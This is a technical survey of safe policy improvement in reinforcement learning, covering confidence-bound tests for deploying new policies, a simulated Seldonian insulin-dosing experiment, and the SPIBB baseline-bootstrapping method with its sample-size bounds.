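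The remedy is the conservative version of the algorithm, which considers only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. It sets α, the weight of the new policy in the mixture, by cross-validation, which works as follows:

1. Divide the search episodes into equal groups, at most 20. Ten episodes make five groups of two.
2. For a given α, find the best mixture using all groups but one, and score it on the group left out.
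3. Repeat until each group has been left out once, and average the scores.
4. Take the α with the highest average and search again with all the search episodes.

### When the old policy gave way

All the experiments used δ = 0.05 and set the limit at an estimate of the old policy's return. On Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times at each data size (50, 200, 900 and 5,000 episodes). They compared the truncated bound with the t-test and the BCa bootstrap.

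With 50 episodes, the truncated bound kept the old policy in every run, so the performance loss was the full gap between the old policy and the best one. It certified an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap certified improvements with about 50 episodes, and the t-test fell between the bootstrap and the truncated bound. With 5,000 episodes, all three methods found an optimal policy, so there was almost no performance loss.

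Cross-validation changed neither the bound nor the confidence level, so more than half of the 900 episodes had been needed to make up for badly chosen candidates.

The confidence level had a modest effect by comparison. For a given cap, n and δ enter the truncated bound almost entirely through the ratio ln(2/δ)/n, so the data needed for the same candidate grow in proportion to ln(2/δ). If 900 episodes are enough at 95% confidence, the requirement at other levels is roughly:

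| Confidence level | Episodes with the truncated bound |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,850 |
| 95% | 900 |
| 90% | 730 |
| 50% | 340 |

Even a user who accepted a coin-flip guarantee would need several times as many episodes as the bootstrap used at a nominal 95%.

The gridworld experiment used a four-by-four grid in which each move gives a reward of -1 and an episode lasts at most ten moves. The old policy's return was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the version Thomas reports, only the bootstrap with cross-validation improved the policy with 50 episodes, while every method improved it with 700. Cross-validation helped the truncated bound a great deal with 700 episodes, but it slightly hurt the bootstrap because it sometimes restricted the search when there was no overfitting to prevent.

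The marketing experiment used a simulator fitted to the Fortune 20 company's records. The bootstrap improved the policy with data from about 1,000 visitors and the truncated bound with data from a few thousand, far fewer than the 2 million in the earlier test. The comparison is loose because the companies and policies differ, but an algorithm that picks its own candidate can avoid policies whose weights make them hard to certify.

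Thomas and colleagues also tested Daedalus, which repeats the whole procedure as data arrive and collects new episodes each time with the best policy certified so far. On Mountain Car with 200 episodes, Daedalus reached a return between 0.7 and 0.86 with the t-test or the bootstrap, compared with about 0.6 for a single round. Episodes from a better policy are more informative about policies that are better still. The 5% limit (δ) applies to each round, so the risk over k rounds can reach kδ. Thomas (2017) gave this figure in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, correcting the original 2δ.

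These experiments measured average returns and, except at 50 episodes, did not count how often the old policy was kept. Later comparisons such as *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) report how often each method finds an improvement.

### What the unused error allowance cost

The researchers allowed an error rate of 5%. In the gridworld and marketing experiments, no run certified a policy below the limit. On Mountain Car, the error rate was under 0.6% for every bound, with or without cross-validation.

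This does not mean the bounds were ten times too strict, because an error requires the search to propose a policy worse than the limit and the test to pass it. If the search proposes a bad policy one time in ten, errors will occur in only 0.5% of runs even with a perfectly calibrated 5% test. The marketing results also average only ten runs per method, and ten runs without an error rule out only error rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

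Simulated draws from a skewed distribution test the bounds without the search. Thomas and colleagues ran 100,000 such trials, with a true average of 100, before Thomas's million-trial test, and the exact bound made no errors there either. By the rule of three, its true error rate was below about 3 in 100,000, so a user who asked for 95% confidence was getting roughly 99.997% or more.

The extra confidence widens the margin. For 2,000 draws from that distribution, the truncated bound's margin is about 6.3, against 2.6 for the t-test. The truncated bound would need four to five times as many draws to match the t-test's margin. The difference was larger on Mountain Car, where the truncated bound needed 400 to 900 episodes and the t-test needed 50, because importance weights have a heavier tail than the simulated distribution.

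Even when the bound makes errors less often than δ allows, the user cannot simply choose a larger δ to close the gap. The bound has to hold for every distribution with non-negative values, including some on which it would make errors more often, and nobody knows in advance whether the data come from an easier one.

### What the bootstrap gives up

The bootstrap avoids most of this loss by assuming that the sample represents the full distribution well. Thomas and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because medical researchers rely on the same method, and because the assumption that the future will resemble the records is often less accurate. The argument is fair for advertising, where a wrong decision loses some clicks. But the errors from the two assumptions can add up, and more data removes only the bootstrap's error.

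The approximation can also fail badly. In one gridworld test by Thomas, the new policy was worse than the old one, but the average 95% lower bound from the bootstrap was above the new policy's true return. The bootstrap used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that record's return under the old policy. With few records, the estimate therefore still reflects the old policy's return more than the new one's.

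Thomas considers this tolerable because the bound was still a reasonable lower bound for the old policy, so a test against the old policy's return would rarely pass the worse policy. But a company that accepts a small drop in clicks in exchange for some other benefit would set the limit below the old policy's return, and the test could then pass a policy whose return is below that limit.

Returns that are never negative also help, because a sample that misses the rare episodes with very large weights then gives too low an estimate. When returns can be negative, rare harms are a problem again, because the missing episodes may be the disastrous ones.

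### Deploy-or-keep gates since 2024

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the bootstrap test to a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. The system learns with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the current policy drives 39 episodes. The system trains a candidate policy on one third of them and tests it on the rest at 90% confidence. If the candidate passes, it replaces the current policy and the system discards the old episodes. Otherwise the current policy stays, and the system keeps the episodes and adds to them in the next round.

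The final return was higher than that of PPO without the test by 44.7% when a truck cut in suddenly, 108.2% when the car in front braked hard and 64.4% in ordinary traffic. Hu and colleagues compared confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90% and found that a higher level led to fewer replacements and steadier improvement, but they did not count how often the policy changed.

The test did not visibly reduce performance here, since the cautious learner did better than the unrestricted one. Without a test, one bad update also spoils the next batch of data, because the worse policy collects it. Some of the gain may instead come from the extra episodes that the next candidate trains on after each rejection. Returns in this system run from −1 to 1, so the test lacks the protection that non-negative returns give. If a candidate makes a collision much more likely, but the current policy has one in only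 1% of episodes, there is a 77% chance that 26 test episodes will contain no collisions.

Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (*Hi-CoLA*, 2026) used the truncated bound for buses that follow a fixed route but may detour to pick up passengers on request. The bound is slow to compute and gives the learning algorithm little guidance, because a small policy change does not affect a return already at the cap. They therefore made many random variations of the old policy, computed each one's 90% lower bound, and trained a neural network to predict the bound from the policy's parameters. The system adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound, stops when the policy has moved a set distance from the old one, and repeats the process with data from the new policy.

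The table shows the simulated number of passengers per hour in the worst 5% of cases for two old policies. Implicit Q-learning learns from fixed records without a certificate.

| Method | Old policy follows a simple rule | Old policy detours at random |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 57.07 | 53.56 |
| Daedalus, 90% confidence | 57.51 | 56.29 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 61.39 | 61.13 |
| Hi-CoLA, 90% confidence | 63.52 | 63.41 |

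Starting from the simple rule, Hi-CoLA gained 11.3% and Daedalus gained 0.77%. An improvement of at least 6.45 passengers per hour was possible, and Daedalus achieved 0.44 passengers per hour. Kang and colleagues don't report how many times the policy was replaced, but in a smaller test each new policy did better than the one before.

Hi-CoLA's better result does not come with the same guarantee. A 90% bound holds for one policy chosen before anyone looks at the data. Hi-CoLA searches for the policy with the highest predicted bound and, as Kang and colleagues describe it, deploys that policy without testing it on fresh records. The highest of many bounds is likely to be too high by luck, an error the 2015 algorithm avoids by dividing its data. The network's prediction errors add to the problem. Hi-CoLA did perform better in simulation, but part of its advantage over Daedalus may come from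 skipping the test.

Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, still test each update on new episodes, but they limit the size of the update so that the test is easier to pass. Their policy decides which language model in a team to call next and what each one may read. An update can raise or lower the probability of any action by at most a fraction η. With ten decisions, the largest possible importance weight is 2.6 at η = 0.1 and 1,024 at η = 1. The method computes two exact lower bounds on the gain from the new episodes and changes the policy only if the larger one is above zero. On three controlled tasks, it reached the best possible gain and never accepted a harmful update. However, a small step brings a small gain, and every further step needs new test episodes.

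*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Ma and Wu applied two tests to the same series of candidate updates for a simulated robot pushing task. One test, which like Hoeffding's bound depends on the range of possible values, accepted none of the updates. The other compared the old and new policies in pairs and accepted 31.6%, with 2,000 episodes per stage. In separate runs where the robot continued to learn, adopting every update worked better than using either test.

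Other results in the survey favour testing. Robo-COP, which adopts a retrained robot policy only after verifying an improvement, reached a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for retraining on a fixed schedule. In another study, an AI agent repeatedly revised the software around a robot's controller, and accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. When a revision had to beat the current version over 100 trial runs, success rose from 51% to 67%. The results probably differ because the quality of the updates does. A strict test mainly delays updates when most of them are improvements, but when many are harmful, the benefit of rejecting those outweighs the loss of some good ones.

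## Insulin dosing: certifying a limit on harm as well as an improvement

An advertising company can certify clicks alone because clicks are most of what it wants from a policy. Insulin dosing has two conflicting goals. People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they inject some before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over the long term, while too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. A new dosing policy could raise the average reward by preventing many highs while causing a few more lows, and a certificate on the return alone would not rule this out.

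In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues used insulin dosing to show how to certify a limit on the harm itself. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with more kinds of limit and more simulated patients.

### The user names the harm

The designer of an ordinary learning algorithm asks for the policy with the highest score. Thomas and colleagues ask for the best algorithm:

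maximise f(a) subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each limit i

Here a is a learning algorithm, D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and f(a) measures how useful the algorithm is. Each gᵢ measures one kind of undesirable behaviour and is above zero when there is too much of it. The name Seldonian comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

The designer must build the algorithm so that the limits hold. The user, who may be a doctor, only chooses gᵢ and δᵢ, and must be able to recognise harm but need not know which doses cause it. In an example on UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, a medical researcher labels the past blood sugar records that contain hypoglycaemia. The algorithm can then score those days −1 and all others 0, and keep the expected score from falling.

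If the algorithm has too little data, or if the user asks for something impossible, it returns No Solution Found. The framework therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as a change to insulin dosing, because the patient can stay on the doctor's existing settings. Thomas and colleagues concede that it may not fit applications that need a new decision every time.

### A simulated patient and a two-number policy

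The patient was one of ten adults in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times, and one day made up one episode. The policy was a simple dose calculator:

dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

The target of 108 is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). CF is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, and CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, which is close to the best setting for this patient, the calculator recommends 11.8 units for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate at a blood sugar of 180 mg/dL. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, it recommends 14.3 units, and the patient often becomes hypoglycaemic.

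The doctor is assumed to know only rough ranges, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The calculator drew a new pair of values at random from these ranges each day. If it had used the same pair every day, the records would contain no information about any other pair.

A blood glucose reading of x incurs a penalty of (x − 108)²/1623 if it is below the target of 108 and (x − 108)²/3246 if it is above. The day's return is the negative of the average penalty per minute. A minute at 54 has a penalty of 1.8 and a minute at 162 has a penalty of 0.9, so a low reading counts twice as much as a high reading equally far from the target. The harm measure counts only the penalties for low readings. The certificate required that a new policy's expected harm be no greater than the old policy's, with δ = 0.05.

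### Testing 27 candidates on the same days

The algorithm chose among 27 candidates, each of which narrowed the doctor's range to a quarter of its area. Importance sampling would normally give a day inside the smaller range a weight of 4 and a day outside it a weight of 0. Thomas and colleagues used a modified version that counts each day inside once and drops the others, so the estimate of a candidate's harm is the average harm on the days whose settings fell inside its range. The weights multiplied over the 20 advertising choices, but here they do not multiply from one injection to the next because the calculator draws its settings once a day.

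A candidate passes if

its average harm + margin ≤ the old policy's average harm − margin

where each margin comes from a t-test on the relevant days. With 100 days of records, the old policy's average uses all 100 and a candidate's uses about 25, so the candidate's margin is about twice as wide. Among the candidates that pass, the algorithm returns the one with the highest estimated reward.

The algorithm used the union bound rather than setting aside days for a search. It divided δ among 28 bounds (27 candidates and the old policy), so each had an error chance of 0.0018. By a rough calculation, this more than doubles the number of days needed compared with testing one candidate. Splitting the data would in principle have needed fewer days, but a fifth of 100 days leaves only about five days per candidate for choosing among them. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% would roughly double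 the number of days needed again.

Thomas and colleagues also reduced the noise in their estimates with a control variate. They predicted each day's outcome using a model of a similar simulated patient, then used the predictions to cancel part of the random variation. The best settings for that patient would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the original one, so the model could not safely have been used to choose doses, but its predictions still made the estimates less variable.

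The certificate covers only harm, and the improvement in reward is an estimate. To certify both with a combined error chance of 5%, a user has to halve δ for each. That takes about 15% more days if the candidate's advantage is as easy to detect in reward as in harm.

### What the wait cost

Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm 200 times at each data size, from 5 days to a year. For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm that deployed whichever of the 27 candidates had the highest estimated reward, with no safety test.

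The certified algorithm returned a new policy in some runs after a month of data, often after about 75 days, and in every run after about 180 days. None of these policies increased low blood sugar. By the rule of three, 200 runs without a failure mean, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate at any one data size is at most 1.5%.

The standard algorithm always returned a new policy. With little data, that policy often increased low blood sugar, even though the reward already penalised it. With about 75 days of data or more, this happened in at most about 5% of runs.

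Since both changes came at about 75 days, Thomas and colleagues concluded that the guarantee required little extra data. The 2017 version of the experiment was less favourable, because the standard algorithm again became safe after about 75 days but the certified one needed 100 to 150 days to return policies frequently. Even in the 2019 version, the certified algorithm kept the old policy in some runs at 75 days, while the standard one never did.

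The possible gain in reward was small. The reward was −0.1116 a day with the doctor's range and about −0.10 with the best new policies, so each day without a new policy lost at most about 0.012. This is roughly the difference between blood sugar staying 19 mg/dL above the target and staying 18 mg/dL above it.

If the fallback rate falls evenly from 100% at 30 days to zero at 180 days, the average wait is 105 days and the expected loss is at most 1.2 of the 4.2 that the best policy could have gained in a year. A doctor who knew in advance that 75 days of records were enough would still have lost 0.9 while collecting them. So the certificate accounts for about 0.35 of the loss, and the time spent collecting records accounts for the rest. The actual loss would be somewhat higher, because a doctor who repeats the test as records arrive needs a stricter test each time.

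Waiting also prolonged the patient's exposure to low blood sugar. Under the doctor's range, the patient spent 1.02% of the time, about 15 minutes a day, below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycaemia. Every policy that the certified algorithm returned reduced this time. Over a 105-day wait, the patient spends about 26 hours below the threshold, some of which an earlier switch would have prevented. When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the patient is protected from a worse policy but stays on one that already does harm.

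### The choice of limit changes the price

Thomas and colleagues changed the definition of harm in further runs, 32 for each setting. The algorithm needed more data when they limited the share of the day spent below 70 mg/dL. That share is zero on many days, whereas the original measure counts every reading under 108 and so gives some information about harm almost every day.

When the limit was instead on time spent above 180 mg/dL, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every run, a fallback rate of 100%. A check of all 27 candidates showed that each one either increased that time or lowered the reward, so certification lost no performance. The standard algorithm kept increasing the time above 180 mg/dL even with a year of data. For eight of the ten simulated adults, the algorithm with the limit usually returned no solution, because no improvement was possible within the limit.

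The initial range also affects how much data the algorithm needs, because a bad baseline is easier to beat by a clear margin. With a much worse range, 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF, it found certified policies with little data, and they reduced both high and low blood sugar.

All these results come from a simulator and a calculator with two settings. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people. Thomas and colleagues say a clinical version should also account for insulin still active from earlier injections and for physical activity. Each added setting makes the range larger, so fewer past days resemble any given candidate and certification takes longer. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* shows users how to build such an algorithm for a dose calculator.

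### Why the experiment used an approximate test

The insulin algorithm is only quasi-Seldonian because it uses a t-test instead of an exact bound such as Hoeffding's. Thomas and colleagues chose the t-test because their earlier exact methods for reinforcement learning often needed more data than a small application can supply.

The comparison of the two versions used a simpler problem, predicting job applicants' ability from their résumés. The limit capped the difference in average prediction error between two groups of applicants. The version with Hoeffding's bound needed about 500,000 records to return an answer more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 1,500. The t-test version still broke the limit less than 5% of the time.

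One patient produces 365 records a year, which by a rough calculation is far too few for exact bounds. The harm measure could in theory reach 108²/1623 = 7.2 in a day, while the old policy's average harm was at most 0.11. Even a candidate that causes no lows can pass only if the two margins add up to less than 0.11. With Hoeffding's bound, this takes about 118,000 days of data, or more than 320 years. If blood sugar could never fall below 40 mg/dL, it would still take about 50 years. The empirical Bernstein bound would need at least 14 years with the full range.

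After 75 days, each candidate had only about 19 days of its own data, so the t-test could miss rare, severe lows. The graded harm measure reduces this risk because it also counts mild lows, which are more common. The control variate also made the algorithm return harmful policies less often, though even without it this happened in far fewer than 5% of runs.

### Would a heavier penalty have done the same?

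The reward already penalises lows, and in theory weighting that penalty by the limit's Lagrange multiplier gives the same policy as imposing the limit. A critic could therefore argue that the certificate is unnecessary, because the designer could raise the penalty until lows become rare and deploy the best policy immediately.

Thomas and colleagues reply that nobody can set the weight in advance. In the clinic example, the multiplier halved when harm rose along a curve instead of a straight line, even though the best policy stayed the same. So a user who doesn't know how harm responds to the dose can't tell which weight is right. A limit is easier to choose because it is in units the user understands, such as minutes of low blood sugar.

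Their regression experiments support this. In the job applicant problem, a weight of about 4.9 kept the average difference between the groups within the limit of 0.1. They found that weight by testing each value on 1,000 simulated data sets, which a real user would not have. Half that weight left too large a difference, and double made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. In Thomas and colleagues' test on the real grades of 43,303 Brazilian students, where the limit was 0.05, a weight of 1.0 reduced the gap between men and women from 0.28 grade points to 0.04, while a weight of 0.1 reduced it only to 0.26. A weight of 1.0 would have been much too small for the job applicants, even though their limit was less strict.

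The insulin results are more favourable to the critic. With the reward unchanged, the standard algorithm was safe in at least 95% of runs after about 75 days, without ever keeping the old policy. Its earlier failures came mostly from noise, and a heavier penalty would have relied on the same noisy estimates of harm. But the 75-day figure comes from hundreds of simulated runs, and a doctor with 75 records from one patient cannot tell whether that is enough data for that patient. When the concern was time above 180, the penalty weight was wrong, and more data did not help. The experiment used a single weight from earlier research, so it does not show how well a tuned penalty would have performed.

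A designer can also add the penalty to the search and keep the safety test, as Thomas and colleagues did for the student grades. The gap was 0.03 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 0.00 with a weight of 1.0, so both results met the limit. With the test in place, a badly chosen weight can make the predictions less accurate or lead to No Solution Found, but the chance of deploying a rule that breaks the limit stays at about 5% or less.

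## Improving a policy from a fixed dataset: the gap between the proven and the practical sample size

The insulin calculator needed only one importance weight per day, but most policies act many times per episode. An alternative to importance sampling for such policies is to use the records to estimate how the environment responds to each action, then calculate any policy's expected return. This suits problems where new data is slow to collect, such as crop management, where the result of a decision may take years to appear.

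### A model estimated from the records

A finite Markov decision process describes such a problem with a set of states S, a set of actions A, the average reward for each action in each state, and the probability of moving to each next state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the effective planning horizon is about 20 steps. A state-action pair, or pair for short, is one action in one state, so a problem with 25 states and 4 actions has 100 pairs.

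The baseline policy produced the records, and the aim is a new policy that satisfies

Pr( J(new policy) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is a small loss that the user tolerates. The simplest learner counts how often each action led to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and calculates the best policy for them. This is uncertified learning, and it goes wrong with rarely tried actions. An action that the baseline tried twice and that worked both times looks perfect.

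### Judging both policies in the same model

A cautious learner considers every model that the data do not rule out, meaning all transition probabilities within some margin of the observed frequencies. The usual safety test then compares the new policy's worst return over these models with the baseline's best return over them. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which this test rejects a better policy. Both policies pass through a state that is worth either +10 or −10, and the data do not show which. The new policy also earns 1 more than the baseline in an earlier state.

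| | If the uncertain state is worth +10 | If it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |

The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although the new policy is better by 1 in both models. When the uncertainty is large, even the baseline can fail this test when compared with itself.

Petrik and colleagues proposed comparing each candidate policy with the baseline within each model, and looking for the policy whose smallest improvement across the models is largest. They call this minimising the robust baseline regret. The baseline's improvement over itself is always 0, so the solution is never worse than the baseline if the true model is in the set. The solution may have to randomise. If one action gains 1 in one model and nothing in another, and a second action does the reverse, neither guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees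 an expected gain of 0.5.

This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues proved this by showing that any Boolean satisfiability problem, a standard hard puzzle in logic, can be rewritten in this form. Even finding the smallest improvement that one given policy could make over the baseline is NP-hard, because the returns of both policies depend on the same model. The problem becomes easy if the results of the baseline's actions are known exactly, so their practical algorithm assumes that they are. That is reasonable when the baseline always takes the same action in a state and the records contain many examples of it. If the baseline sometimes tries every action, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the algorithm learns a policy without a safety guarantee.

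### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoided the hard problem with a rule called SPIBB. The user picks a threshold N. If a state-action pair occurs fewer than N times in the dataset, the new policy takes that action in that state exactly as often as the baseline does. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that occur at least N times.

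Suppose a helpdesk ticket can be new, reopened or closed. A program tries fix A, B or C on a new ticket. If the fix works, the ticket closes and earns 1; otherwise it is reopened. The program then either retries or passes the ticket to a technician, after which the ticket closes and earns 1 if the problem is solved. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Baseline's probability | Times tried | Times solved |
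|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Fix A | 70% | 140 | 70 |
| New | Fix B | 29% | 56 | 42 |
| New | Fix C | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Reopened | Retry | 75% | 63 | 21 |
| Reopened | Technician | 25% | 21 | 14 |

If these frequencies are right except that fix C actually solves only 20% of problems, it will solve two out of two 4% of the time.

With N = 20, the calculation starts with reopened tickets. A technician solves 14 of 21, so calling one is worth 0.67, while a retry is worth 0.33. Both actions have at least 20 records, so the new policy always calls the technician. For new tickets, fix B is worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.90 and fix A is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.80. Fix C appears to be worth 1.00, but it has only two records, so it keeps its 1% probability and fix B gets the other 99%. The new policy's true return is 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the baseline.

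Uncertified learning uses fix C on every ticket. Its predicted return is 1.00, but its actual return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.68, which is worse than the baseline. The best possible return is 0.90. The table shows how the choice of N changes the result.

| N | Actions that keep the baseline's probability | True return | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncertified) | None | 0.68 | 0.22 |
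| 20 | Fix C | 0.90 | under 0.01 |
| 30 | Fix C, technician | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 60 | Fix C, technician, fix B | 0.73 | 0.17 |

At N = 60, so few actions can change that the new policy is identical to the baseline. At intermediate values of N, the procedure keeps the baseline in some places and improves on it in others, whereas the tests used for advertising and insulin accept or reject a policy as a whole.

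Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. If both uses of fix C had failed, the variant would stop using it, while the original rule would keep using it on 1% of tickets. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but their safety proof covers only the original rule.

### The proven threshold

The proof says how large N must be. With V for the largest possible return,

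N = 32 V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The formula comes from setting the tolerated loss equal to the worst effect of the estimation errors:

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

The square root is the margin on one pair's estimated transition probabilities. It bounds the total difference between the true probabilities and observed frequencies of the next states, which is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. There are 2^|S| such sets, so the union bound covers 2^|S| possible errors for each pair. The factor |S||A| covers all the pairs, and the 2 in front covers errors in both the rewards and the transitions.

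V appears outside the square root because mistaking one next state for another can lose up to the whole return, and 1/(1 − γ) appears because such an error can recur at every step of the planning horizon. The 4 is the product of two 2s, one because errors in the rewards and in the transitions add up, and the other because these errors affect both the new policy and the baseline. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the 2 for rewards and transitions is unnecessary, which would divide N by four, but they had not proved it. The full theorem also subtracts the new policy's estimated advantage over the baseline from ζ. The threshold leaves this out because nobody knows the advantage before looking at the data.

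With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 33 million records of each state-action pair that the policy is to change. If the baseline tried all 100 pairs equally often, the dataset would need 3.3 billion steps. The three-state helpdesk would need about 2.5 million records per pair. Because it rarely calls a technician, it would have to handle about 24 million tickets before the policy could change how often it does so.

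The table changes one thing at a time in the 25-state problem.

| Change | Records needed per pair |
|---|---|
| None | 33 million |
| δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05 | 38 million |
| δ = 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 30 million |
| γ = 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 8.2 million |
| ζ = 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 8.2 million |
| ζ = 1 instead of 0.1 | 328,000 |

Making δ fifty times smaller raises the requirement by only 15%, because δ contributes 3.0 to a logarithm of 25.6, while the 2^|S| sets of next states contribute 17.3. The planning horizon and the tolerated loss have larger effects, multiplying the requirement by 20² = 400 and by 100. When returns lie between 0 and 1, a tolerated loss of 1 allows any policy, so with fewer than 328,000 records per pair there is no useful guarantee.

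### Replacing one large question with many small ones

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removed the factor 2^|S| by using the fact that an action with many possible next states is equivalent to a chain of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an action leads to state 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first question is whether the next state is 1, and the answer is yes with probability 0.5. If the answer is no, the second question is whether the next state is 2, and the answer is yes with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Otherwise, the next state is 3. The chain gives every next state its original probability, and with no discounting or reward between questions, every policy keeps its return.

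After this change, each step has only two possible results, so 2^|S| shrinks to 2² = 4. The chains add extra states, at most |S|²|A| in total, and the union bound has to cover all of them. The logarithm becomes

ln( 8 |S|² |A|² / δ )

which grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of with the number itself. With four actions, the new formula needs less data for any problem of seven states or more. Nobody has to build the chains in practice. They appear only in the proof, and the SPIBB algorithm runs as before with a smaller N.

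A yes-or-no question also has just one unknown probability, so Wienhöft and colleagues could use a tighter interval for it. They start from a uniform prior, update it with the counts and get a beta distribution, the same family that gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. The interval is widest when the two answers are equally common, and its width after n records is then

1 − 2 I⁻¹( n/2 + 1, n/2 + 1 )

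where I⁻¹, the inverse incomplete beta function, returns the point that has a chosen small share of the distribution below it. Here that share is δ/(2|S|²|A|²). No formula gives N directly, but a computer quickly finds the smallest N that works.

The table gives the records needed per pair for the earlier settings, in millions.

| States | Original | Yes-or-no chains | Chains with beta interval |
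|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 18 | 13 |
| 100 | 101 | 22 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 28 | 22 |

For about 100 states, *More for Less* states that the chains reduce the required sample size by a factor of ten, but its formulas give a factor of about five. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that more than 10 million records per pair is still infeasible. The chains leave the factors for the planning horizon and the tolerated loss unchanged. The confidence level matters a little more with the chains, since moving δ to 0.001 raises the requirement by 27% instead of 15%.

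To measure the practical benefit, they ran SPIBB with a small N chosen by hand, calculated the loss ζ that this N guarantees, and found the smaller N that guarantees the same ζ under each new bound. They did this 1,000 times for each dataset size on a 25-state grid, a 25-state river on which a boat must avoid a waterfall, and a 376-state resource-gathering game. On the grid, the beta version needed about half as much data as the original to beat the baseline. On all three problems, the amount of data needed fell roughly in proportion to N.

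### Average runs and worst runs

Experiments with SPIBB use values of N between about 3 and 1,000. Laroche and colleagues tested it on a five-by-five grid, where a robot earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner and each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6, so even the proven threshold for ζ = 0.1 would allow a loss half as large as the possible gain. For each dataset size, they generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

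| Method | Average run | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified learning | Above the baseline, well short of the best policy | Far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets |
| Importance-sampling test of Thomas and colleagues | More cautious with little data, slightly better than uncertified learning with more | Close to the baseline |
| Penalty for rarely tried actions | Among the best | Well below the baseline with little data |
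| SPIBB | Slightly behind the best | Above the baseline, except with a low N and ten episodes |
| SPIBB variant | Among the best | Above the baseline |

More data does not reliably protect uncertified learning, because the baseline tries some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. With so many state-action pairs, some of these rare actions will look far better than they are. The penalty method subtracts reward for such actions, but it worked well only when the penalty was close to 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like uncertified learning, and at 0.004 or more the robot stayed where data were plentiful and ignored the goal. The importance-sampling method did best at δ = 0.9, a confidence level of only 10%.

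Caution reduces performance most clearly when the baseline is bad. Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and 4 actions, and set N = 10. When the baseline was only slightly better than random choice, uncertified learning had the best results both on average and in its worst runs, and SPIBB needed larger datasets to catch up. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs, and the variant also had the best average.

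Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the all-or-nothing count with a budget. For each state,

sum over actions of e(a) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε

where e(a) is the margin on that action's estimated value and ε is the budget. In the helpdesk example at δ = 0.05, the margins for fixes A, B and C are 0.29, 0.46 and 2.43. A budget of 0.3 lets the program move 40 percentage points from A to B, but only 11 from A to C. With the hard rule at N = 60, it could not have moved any.

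On random problems with a strong baseline, uncertified learning and the penalty method had the highest average returns but failed in their worst runs. The soft method beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. With ε = 2, even the worst 0.1% of the soft method's runs were slightly unsafe only when the baseline was strongest and the dataset had fewer than 20 episodes.

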